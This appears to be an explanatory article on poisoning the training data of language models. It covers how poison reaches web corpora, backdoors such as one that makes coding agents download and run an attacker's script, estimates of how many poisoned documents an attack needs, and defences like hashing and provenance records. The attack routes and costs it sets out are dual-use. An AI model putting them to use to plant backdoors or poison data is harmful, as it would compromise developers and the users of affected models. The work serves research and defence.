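# Preventing Training Data Poisoning Versus Repairing Poisoned Models

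## How poisoned data changes a model, and where defenders can act

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples, known as poison, and the trained model then behaves in a way its developer never intended. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are especially vulnerable because developers gather most of their training text from the open web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, which anyone can write. A developer can defend a model by keeping poison out of the data before training or by removing its effects from the model afterwards.

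*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of state propaganda in web archives by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, traces a false claim from a web page to a language model's output. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, archived the article at least 17 times that year. When researchers later gave the article's opening sentence to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose knowledge ends in December 2023, it produced the rest almost word for word.

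There is no evidence that RT wrote the article with AI in mind, and reciting a text when given its first line is a modest change in a model's behaviour. Meta also filters its own data, so a copy in Common Crawl does not prove that Meta trained on that copy. Still, an attacker would use the same route to get a page written to poison models into training data. DFRLab thinks the operators of the Pravda network, a large collection of pro-Kremlin websites, are almost certainly trying this already, though most of their pages are too recent to test on Llama 3.1.

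### From a web page to a released model

A language model consists of code and a very large table of numbers, called its weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program takes a stretch of text and has the model assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it. That average does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true.

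Before pretraining, though, a page has to get into the data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced how a comment that an attacker posts under an article on someone else's website could get in. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. One of their sample comments is a question about whether Boeing is a better manufacturer than Airbus for cargo airlines, followed by the answer that it is.

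A crawler first has to copy the page. Common Crawl's crawler fetches the raw HTML without running the page's scripts, so it picks up a comment in the HTML but misses anything a script would load later. Graf and colleagues ruled out programmatic advertisements as a way to poison the data because scripts load the advertisement's text, so it never reaches the archive. Common Crawl does little cleaning of its own. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it deliberately keeps material such as hate speech because some researchers want to study it, and it leaves curation to the archive's users.

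Next, the developer runs software that strips out menus and other boilerplate and keeps the plain text. Curation then typically removes duplicates, pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too repetitive, and pages in the wrong language, before a small classifier scores the writing quality of what remains. Graf and colleagues note that these filters work on whole documents and are not designed to detect attacks. A forty-word comment under a long, well-written article will therefore tend to pass or fail along with the article.

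Pretraining on the surviving text produces a base model, which continues any text it is given. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a model that can run commands and use other software). Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same kind of training to example answers. They then adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, and many finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems. The developer then releases the model, either as an online service or as a file of weights that anyone can download.

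Outsiders can reach post-training data, but less easily, since developers mostly assemble it privately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who write example answers. Some developers also now train agents on records of visits to live websites, where an attacker may control what the agent encounters. Poison added during pretraining has a different obstacle, because the behaviour it teaches must survive every later training stage to reach users.

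Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a planted page can distort an answer even if it was never in the training data. This is much easier to fix, because the operator can block the site. From the outside, it is hard to tell whether an error came from training or from live search. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes how chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI treated "bixonimania", a made-up eye condition, as real, but the source of the error cannot be determined from their answers alone.

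### Why a rare pattern can take hold

It seems odd that a sliver of bad text could matter among billions of good pages. Let ε be the poisoning rate, here the share of training tokens that are poison. The quantity that training lowers is then

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison,

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on clean and poisoned text. If ε is one in a thousand, the clean text appears to outvote the poison by 999 to 1.

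A model learns what comes next in a given context, so the effect of poison depends on its share of the examples of that context, not its share of the whole corpus. Suppose the attacker always puts the same odd string of characters before the same command, and no clean document contains that string. Every example of what follows the string is then poison, however small ε is. Training can lower L_poison without raising L_clean if the model has enough capacity to treat text with the string differently from text without it, as large models do. Ordinary performance does not change because ordinary text never contains the string.

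The same reasoning suggests that poisoning should be hard when many clean pages contradict it. If an attacker wanted a model to place Paris in Italy, the two terms in the equation would pull in opposite directions, and the clean pages would vastly outnumber the poisoned ones. Changing what a model says about the relative merits of Boeing and Airbus should be easier, though still harder than teaching it to respond to an odd string, because clean pages on the subject are fewer and disagree with one another. Consistency also matters, because if the odd string came before a different command each time, the model would have no single command to learn. Repetition matters too, since one example moves the weights only a little, but in some experiments an attack needed only a few hundred documents.

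Rare patterns also get into training data by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that began appearing in scientific papers, and *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to AI training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* identifies Common Crawl as the likely entry point. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced the phrase where older models did not, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 later produced it too. The training data presumably contained very little text to contradict it.

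### What attackers want

Attackers differ in which inputs they want a model to fail on and which they want it to handle as before. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calls the first distribution of inputs D_targ and the second D_clean. Older research, mostly on classifiers, used this distinction to separate availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors, and NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same names in its taxonomy. Research on language models has added attacks that shift a model's beliefs or preferences.

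An availability attack aims to lower a model's general accuracy, so D_targ covers everything and D_clean is empty. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, attempts this. Futurism reported that it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to a practically endless stream of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers openly say they want to damage AI systems. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a wider protest movement with the same goal. This goal is hard to achieve because the faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training data.

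**Causing an error on chosen inputs.** Here D_targ is a small set of inputs that the attacker picks in advance. Shadowcast does this to models that describe images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, explain that the poison brings the model's internal representation of one concept close to that of another, so the model describes a picture of the first as if it showed the second. The attack works on unaltered pictures.

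**Planting a backdoor.** A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example aimed at coding agents. One of its poison documents reads like a commit message, the short note a programmer attaches to a code change. It describes a routine repair and mentions in passing that a certain file path containing the word "anthropic" now requires a certain command, which downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. A model that has learned this rule may issue the command when it later works on a machine with such a path. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they don't have to decide in advance what harm it will do.

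Hu and colleagues also used a more traditional trigger, a run of ten rare punctuation marks that never occurs in normal text. An attacker has to get the model to read such a string, for instance by putting it on a web page that the agent will visit. A file path containing a company's name can appear in normal use without the attacker placing it there, so a backdoor triggered by one is hard to separate from an attack on chosen inputs.

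**Shifting stated beliefs or preferences.** The Boeing comment belongs in this group. The attack changes what the model says about a topic, without needing a trigger, and testers often have no correct answer to check it against. The attacker uses the model to reach its users, who see what looks like an ordinary opinion. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested belief manipulation as one of four attack objectives on models poisoned during pretraining.

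### Two measures of an attack and a repair

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the backdoor in the commit message, a test input is a request with the trigger, and the attack succeeds if the model's output contains the malicious command.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts each input gets, because language models choose their words partly at random. Hu and colleagues run the agent 32 times on each request and count a success if the command appears even once. They reason that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes about 48% over 32 attempts, so an attack success rate means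 little without the number of attempts.

To test for beliefs, Graf and colleagues take pairs of sentences that are identical except that the two companies' names are swapped. They count how often the model gives the higher probability to the sentence that favours the attacker's company. Even an unpoisoned model would not score zero, because it has to rate one sentence in each pair as more probable. The useful comparison is therefore with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

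The other measure is performance on clean inputs (those without the trigger). Hu and colleagues measure this with standard multiple-choice tests after pretraining, and with the accuracy of the agent's commands on ordinary tasks after post-training. A competent attacker wants these scores to stay unchanged. The threat model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes staying covert as part of the attacker's goal, which is why a standard evaluation can miss a backdoor completely.

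A repair has to lower the attack success rate while preserving clean performance, and either measure alone can make a poor repair look good. Replacing every weight with a random number would bring the attack success rate to zero but make the model worthless, while leaving the model alone would preserve both its clean performance and the backdoor. If the poison lowers general accuracy, the two measures are the same, because the loss of clean performance is the attack. With a backdoor, researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean performance, which the attacker took care not to disturb.

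### What prevention and repair each require

Prevention requires access to the training data and, ideally, a record of each document's source, date and later changes. Defenders do not always need a theory of how the attack works. For example, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with newly added comments as riskier. Only someone with the crawls can do this, but it would work the same way whatever the comments were for.

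Repair starts with a trained model that someone has reason to suspect, such as a malicious document found later in the training data or a user's report of strange behaviour. The options then depend heavily on how much the defender knows. A developer who has the poisoned examples can try unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. A defender with only a general worry has to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown behaviour. Li and colleagues observe that defences applied after training usually assume access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples.

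The developer who trained the model has the data, the weights and any records that exist, but cannot know everything in the data because nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus. Someone who downloads a model usually has only the weights. In an article excerpted by Information for Practice, Snoswell and colleagues complain that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data. A few projects, such as Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, publish their data and the tools used to filter it. People who download these models can search the data for poison, but attackers can also study it for weaknesses.

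Someone who downloads only a model's weights can still run the model on any input, look at its internal activity and train it further. Scanning the files for malware is also sensible, but it addresses a different danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, a familiar security problem, from a backdoor, which is a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that is stored in its weights with everything else it has learned. Customers who reach a model only through an online service have even less access, and they cannot use Microsoft's backdoor scanner because it needs the model's files.

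Many companies download a model and then train it further on their own data or on a downloaded dataset. They can inspect this data, but not the data the model was originally trained on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns such users that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

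The standard for any repair is retraining from scratch without the poison, which produces the model the developer would have had without the attack. A cheaper method is good to the extent that it comes close to that model on both measures. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix once harmful content is in a model's weights, while Graf and colleagues say more cautiously that it may be necessary. Retraining costs as much as the original training run, and a downloader without the data cannot attempt it. Even for the developer, it works only if someone has found the poison first, because a second run on the same data would teach the model the same behaviour.

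## Estimating how much poison an attacker can get into a training run

A developer deciding what to spend on defences against poisoning needs to estimate both how much poison an attacker could get into the training data and how much the attack needs to work. An attacker who can place a thousand documents is a serious problem if the attack needs 250, but hardly a problem if it needs a million. Most studies measure only one of the two, and they use different units (images, documents, tokens, shares of a corpus), so combining their results takes some care.

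### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

For years, poisoning researchers started by assuming that an attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could gain that access and found two routes that were open at the time.

One route is through image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which are lists of several hundred million web addresses, each with a caption. The maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one decides which images the user receives from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different things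 at the same address.

LAION-400M and COYO-700M are distributed as lists of image URLs, so an attacker can poison them by buying expired domains that appear in the lists. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. To see whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

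They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model on the altered dataset, aiming to make it mislabel one particular picture, and this worked 60% of the time.

An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism quickly, but dataset builders use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order on a public schedule, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when most of them would be copied. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that well-timed edits, an attack they called frontrunning, could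 have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

Whether 6.5% of Wikipedia is a lot depends on whether we count documents or measure their share of the training corpus. English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, so 6.5% of it would be more than 400,000 documents. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, so 6.5% of it would be about 0.004% of that corpus.

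These numbers describe 2022 and 2023, and some conditions have since changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes that let users check whether an image has changed since the maintainer saw it. The most popular download tool added an option to make that check, but three newer datasets came out without hashes. For the snapshot problem, Carlini and colleagues suggested randomising the order or delaying publication. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but that doesn't show it was fixed. The $60 figure is best read as evidence of how little security these datasets had, rather than as a current price.

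### Comments on other people's websites

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary pages in Common Crawl, where an attacker can't know in advance which pages will end up in a corpus. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated a probability for the comment attack described earlier. They multiplied three rates:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives curation).

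The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in archived pages with poison averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the tools that built Dolma 3. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

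An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus has to try about n/p pages, where p is the probability that an attempt on a single page succeeds. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts would end immediately because the page doesn't take comments, so the attacker would post comments on only about 6,300 pages.

The 3.4% includes pages that display comments but may not accept them from strangers. In a larger count from the same crawl, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they passed curation as often as the rest, the probability would drop to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. That is still within the range of 100,000 to a million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

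Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Graf and colleagues posted comments only to a test site on their own machines and simulated the rest. Their method can't detect whether a moderator deletes the comment or a server blocks automated posting. They also assume that the crawler visits the page after the comment is posted. Accounting for these problems would lower the estimate. The curation rate comes from a single open pipeline, and a commercial developer may crawl other pages and filter them more or less strictly, so 5.5% could be much too high or too low for that developer.

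An attacker might beat the average survival rate by choosing pages that are likely to pass the filters. Rewriting the comment seems to help little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite comments over several rounds using the filters' decisions as feedback, and survival did not rise significantly. This is expected because the filters evaluate whole pages.

The same calculation gives essentially zero for programmatic advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements. Some developers may crawl with a full browser, which does run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages that way. Most of the slots then held isolated frames that text extraction can't read, and the little text outside the frames was Google's own filler or stray code rather than anything advertisers had written.

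Getting a document into the training data is probably harder for an attacker than writing it. Anthropic argues that this difficulty already limited attackers more than the number of documents they could write. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

### How many documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so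 the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was very simple. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

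The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's. If the attack had required a fixed share of training tokens, poisoning the larger model would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

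Souly and colleagues got the same result with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text they train on. The researchers also suspect that the number of weight updates containing poison matters, because packing many poisoned examples into the same update made each less effective.

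It is unclear how far this pattern extends. Anthropic says it may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the study went no higher than 40. The models in the main experiment had only been through pretraining.

The 250 documents in the experiment held about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used would hold around 12,500. To match the token count, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments and would have to attempt more than six million pages. Nobody has shown whether the attacker needs to match the number of documents or the number of tokens. A quality filter might also treat pages of gibberish differently from a fluent comment.

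Graf and colleagues' own training runs are a better match, because they used the kind of comment they had traced through the pipeline as poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. At 0.001%, the poison moved the smallest model's preference towards the attacker's company by 3 percentage points and the largest model's by 11. But the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison, about 520,000 tokens compared with 26,000.

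Comparing models trained on similar amounts of poison is more informative. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on a little under 300,000 poison tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The amount of poison therefore seems to predict the effect on beliefs better than its share of the training data does, although the models also differed in size, which may explain part of this. On these figures, an attacker needs over 5,000 comments and around four million attempted pages to shift preferences by about ten points before post-training, which removed much of the effect.

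Harder behaviours seem to need many more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues tested their coding-agent backdoor at lower poisoning rates, using the rare punctuation trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model. They measured the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. That share was 20% with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned (about 500,000 documents), 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from one training run, so the small rise at the end is probably noise. The backdoor barely worked with 2,500 documents, which is ten times the number that reliably taught models to produce gibberish.

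That result doesn't show whether the count or the share was too low, because the corpus size stayed the same. It may also be too reassuring, because the file-path trigger was far stronger at 0.1%, with 92.7% success, and Hu and colleagues did not test it at lower rates.

### Count or percentage

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the clean and poisoned data separately, but the evidence from these experiments is mixed. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents issue hidden tool calls, reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data,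 and backdoors often worked with about 1,000 or more.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples in the dataset, not their number. The researchers instructed a model to love a particular target, such as Catholicism, had it write short answers to everyday requests, and then removed every answer that referred to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 was as effective as using 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

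The difference may depend on whether the clean data counteracts the poison. Clean examples do little to change how a model responds to a trigger they never contain, but Draganov and colleagues' poison has no trigger in this experiment. Its prompts are everyday requests like the clean ones, so every clean answer trains the model back towards its ordinary behaviour. This is an inference from a few studies, and it has at least one exception. Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that a backdoor planted through preference data failed when less than about 5% of that data was poisoned, even though it had a trigger.

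Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists while instructed to answer in German, and every request came from a user called Michael. Models can pick up a trait from such data even though it contains no German, but this one never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

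Their explanation is that poison alone leaves the model unable to tell whether German goes with number lists or with Michael, and training tends to attach it to the lists. Clean lists rule that out. In a simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. As n_c grows, the last term disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends on the count of poisoned examples and not on their share.

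Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their language experiments used two small models. Unrelated clean data mostly did not have this effect, and at very low poisoning rates, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Still, the result suggests that a suspicious batch of data could look harmless when a model is trained on it alone, then produce a backdoor in the full mixture.

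For attacks that try to make a model worse in general, the share is what counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained small models with larger amounts of poison than backdoor studies use, and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where ε is again the poisoning rate by tokens, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained (this a is unrelated to the constant in the previous formula). A simple argument predicts a = 2. Poison moves the weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose an explanation, based on rare examples that carry much of the useful signal, which allows exponents below 2. In that case,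 cutting the share of poison tenfold reduces the damage by less than a hundredfold, but it does reduce it.

What a defence has to achieve depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attack that needs 0.1% requires 10 billion tokens, or about 200 million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. A filter that catches half of the poison doubles the amount the attacker must plant, and adding clean text increases it further. An attack that needs 250 documents still needs only 250 in a larger corpus, which also offers more places to put them. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it has to catch more than 97.5% of them to leave fewer than 250. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. A developer who limits poison to a percentage of the corpus could stay within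 that limit and still train a backdoored model.

### Who is poisoning data in 2026

The best-known campaigns, such as Poison Fountain, aim to cause general damage rather than plant backdoors. General damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so the activists behind Poison Fountain need to get an enormous volume of faulty code through. A large volume from recognisable addresses is comparatively easy to block, but the campaign could still be a nuisance for a developer who filters carelessly.

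The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is a more plausible threat to models' outputs. Its operators publish on their own websites, so they don't depend on comment sections, and they can repeat a claim across many pages. Similar repetition shifted the models' preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments, although those models were small.

There is much less evidence of deliberate backdoors. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements. That search ended in 2022 and could not have found poisoned text. Attackers also have good reason to hide backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

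## Checking where data and models came from

Attacks using expired domains exploit the delay between a maintainer's first look at the data and a user's download, while well-timed Wikipedia edits exploit the delay before a bad edit is removed. A developer can defend against these attacks with fairly ordinary security practice, by recording what each item contained when it was first accepted and checking later that it hasn't changed. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, gives a reason to do this early. A model learns its behaviour from data, unlike a conventional program, whose instructions are written explicitly, and poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

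### From collection to training

The record starts at collection, when the crawler, or the employee who buys a dataset, stores each item's source and the time. The time matters because web addresses change owners. A developer who learns that a domain changed hands in March can treat copies from April as suspect and copies from February as probably fine.

Next, software computes a cryptographic hash of the content. One such hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

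A hash stored next to a file mostly protects against accidents, since an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too, so the developer also signs the record. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. To avoid signing billions of hashes one at a time, the signer can hash a list of them all and sign that single hash, because a change to any item changes the hash of the list.

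Extraction and curation change the text before training, though, so the original hash no longer matches anything in the training files. For each transformation, the developer therefore logs the hash of the input, the version and settings of the software, and the hash of the output. These entries form a chain, often called lineage, from a training file back to the pages it came from. If someone later finds poison, the developer can also use the chain to identify which training runs included it before retraining without it.

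Finally, the training program recomputes the hashes of the files it is about to read and rejects any that don't match. People often skip this step. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older datasets of celebrity faces, came with hashes for every image but no official download tool. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run a separate program to do it.

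A similar mistake, though not one involving training data, turned up in coding agents in 2026. Plugin marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version by recording that version's hash. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), four major agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, requested the version with the recorded hash but never checked that the code they received matched it. The security company AIR Security disclosed the flaw in September.

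Including hashes in a dataset adds little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all five billion images in the LAION-5B dataset would take about 160 gigabytes, while the images take several hundred terabytes. The main drawback of checking hashes is that a developer has to throw away some good data.

### When a listed image changes

Suppose a dataset contains the address of a photograph of a lighthouse, the caption "lighthouse at dusk" and the hash of the photograph as the maintainer saw it in 2021. Two years later, the owner of the photograph's domain lets it expire. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different picture at the same address. A user who downloads the dataset computes the hash of the new picture, sees that it differs from the recorded one and discards the picture. The attacker can't prevent this, because the recorded hash is in the dataset and not on the attacker's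 server.

If the original owner keeps the domain but shrinks the photograph so that the page loads faster, the file's hash changes and the user discards this picture too, even though it shows the same lighthouse and the caption still fits. Comparing hashes shows that a file changed, but not whether a new owner replaced it maliciously or the original owner made a harmless edit.

In their search for hijacked domains, Carlini and colleagues found one in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, that a new owner had filled with advertisements. Comparing exact hashes in CC3M also wrongly flagged two other domains as having new owners. Their registrations had lapsed, but the owners were the same, and the images had only been saved again in a different way.

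Images often change for harmless reasons. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Requiring matching hashes would therefore have discarded 1.8 million, or about 62%, of the images still online. Nearly all of these were presumably harmless, since the search had found only one domain that looked hijacked. The check has perfect recall against this attack but a very high false positive rate.

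Web content can change a lot in five years, but much of the change may come early. For LAION-400M, the researchers used an image model to compare each picture's representation with the one stored when the dataset came out in November 2021. Of roughly 400 million images, 175 million had changed noticeably by April 2022 and 183 million by August. An exact hash would probably reject more, because it also detects changes too small to affect the image model. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

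A perceptual hash gives similar values for images that look similar, so a resized photo of a lighthouse would still pass the check. The maintainers of COYO-700M published perceptual hashes for their dataset. However, an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so using these hashes recovers the lost data but removes most of the protection.

The six datasets that added hashes after Carlini and colleagues' warning were CC3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The LAION-5B maintainers had already published some hashes, but these covered only the text of each address and caption, which an attacker who buys a domain doesn't change. The download tool img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests the researchers logged, checks hashes only if the user turns the option on and accepts a smaller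 dataset.

Hashes added after a dataset's release can't detect images that were replaced before the hashes were computed. Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so its hashes would have to come from a later download. If an attacker had taken over a domain before that download, the published hash would match the attacker's image, and anyone who later checked the hash would accept that image.

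### Delaying or shuffling a snapshot

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia snapshots, because a bad edit is already in the article when Wikipedia copies it. The attacker has to time the edit well, so Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent such timing.

One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then knows the day of the snapshot but not the hour at which a particular article will be copied, and has to keep the bad edit live all day. If editors revert an edit after Δ hours and the snapshot runs from t₀ to tₙ, the chance that the bad version is not copied is

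1 − Δ/(tₙ − t₀).

English Wikipedia's editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so saving articles in random order over a 24-hour snapshot would protect about 90% of the articles an attacker edits. This would not slow Wikipedia down much, since a snapshot already took nearly a day.

This assumes that the attacker gives up after the first revert. An attacker who restores the edit four times from new accounts keeps it live for about 12.5 hours in total, which poisons about half of the targeted articles. Repeatedly restoring an edit attracts attention, so the true figure depends on how fast editors lock the page or block the accounts.

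The other proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. Based on past edits, giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text from the snapshot. Waiting is the more thorough of the two defences because it works even if the attacker knows when each article will be copied.

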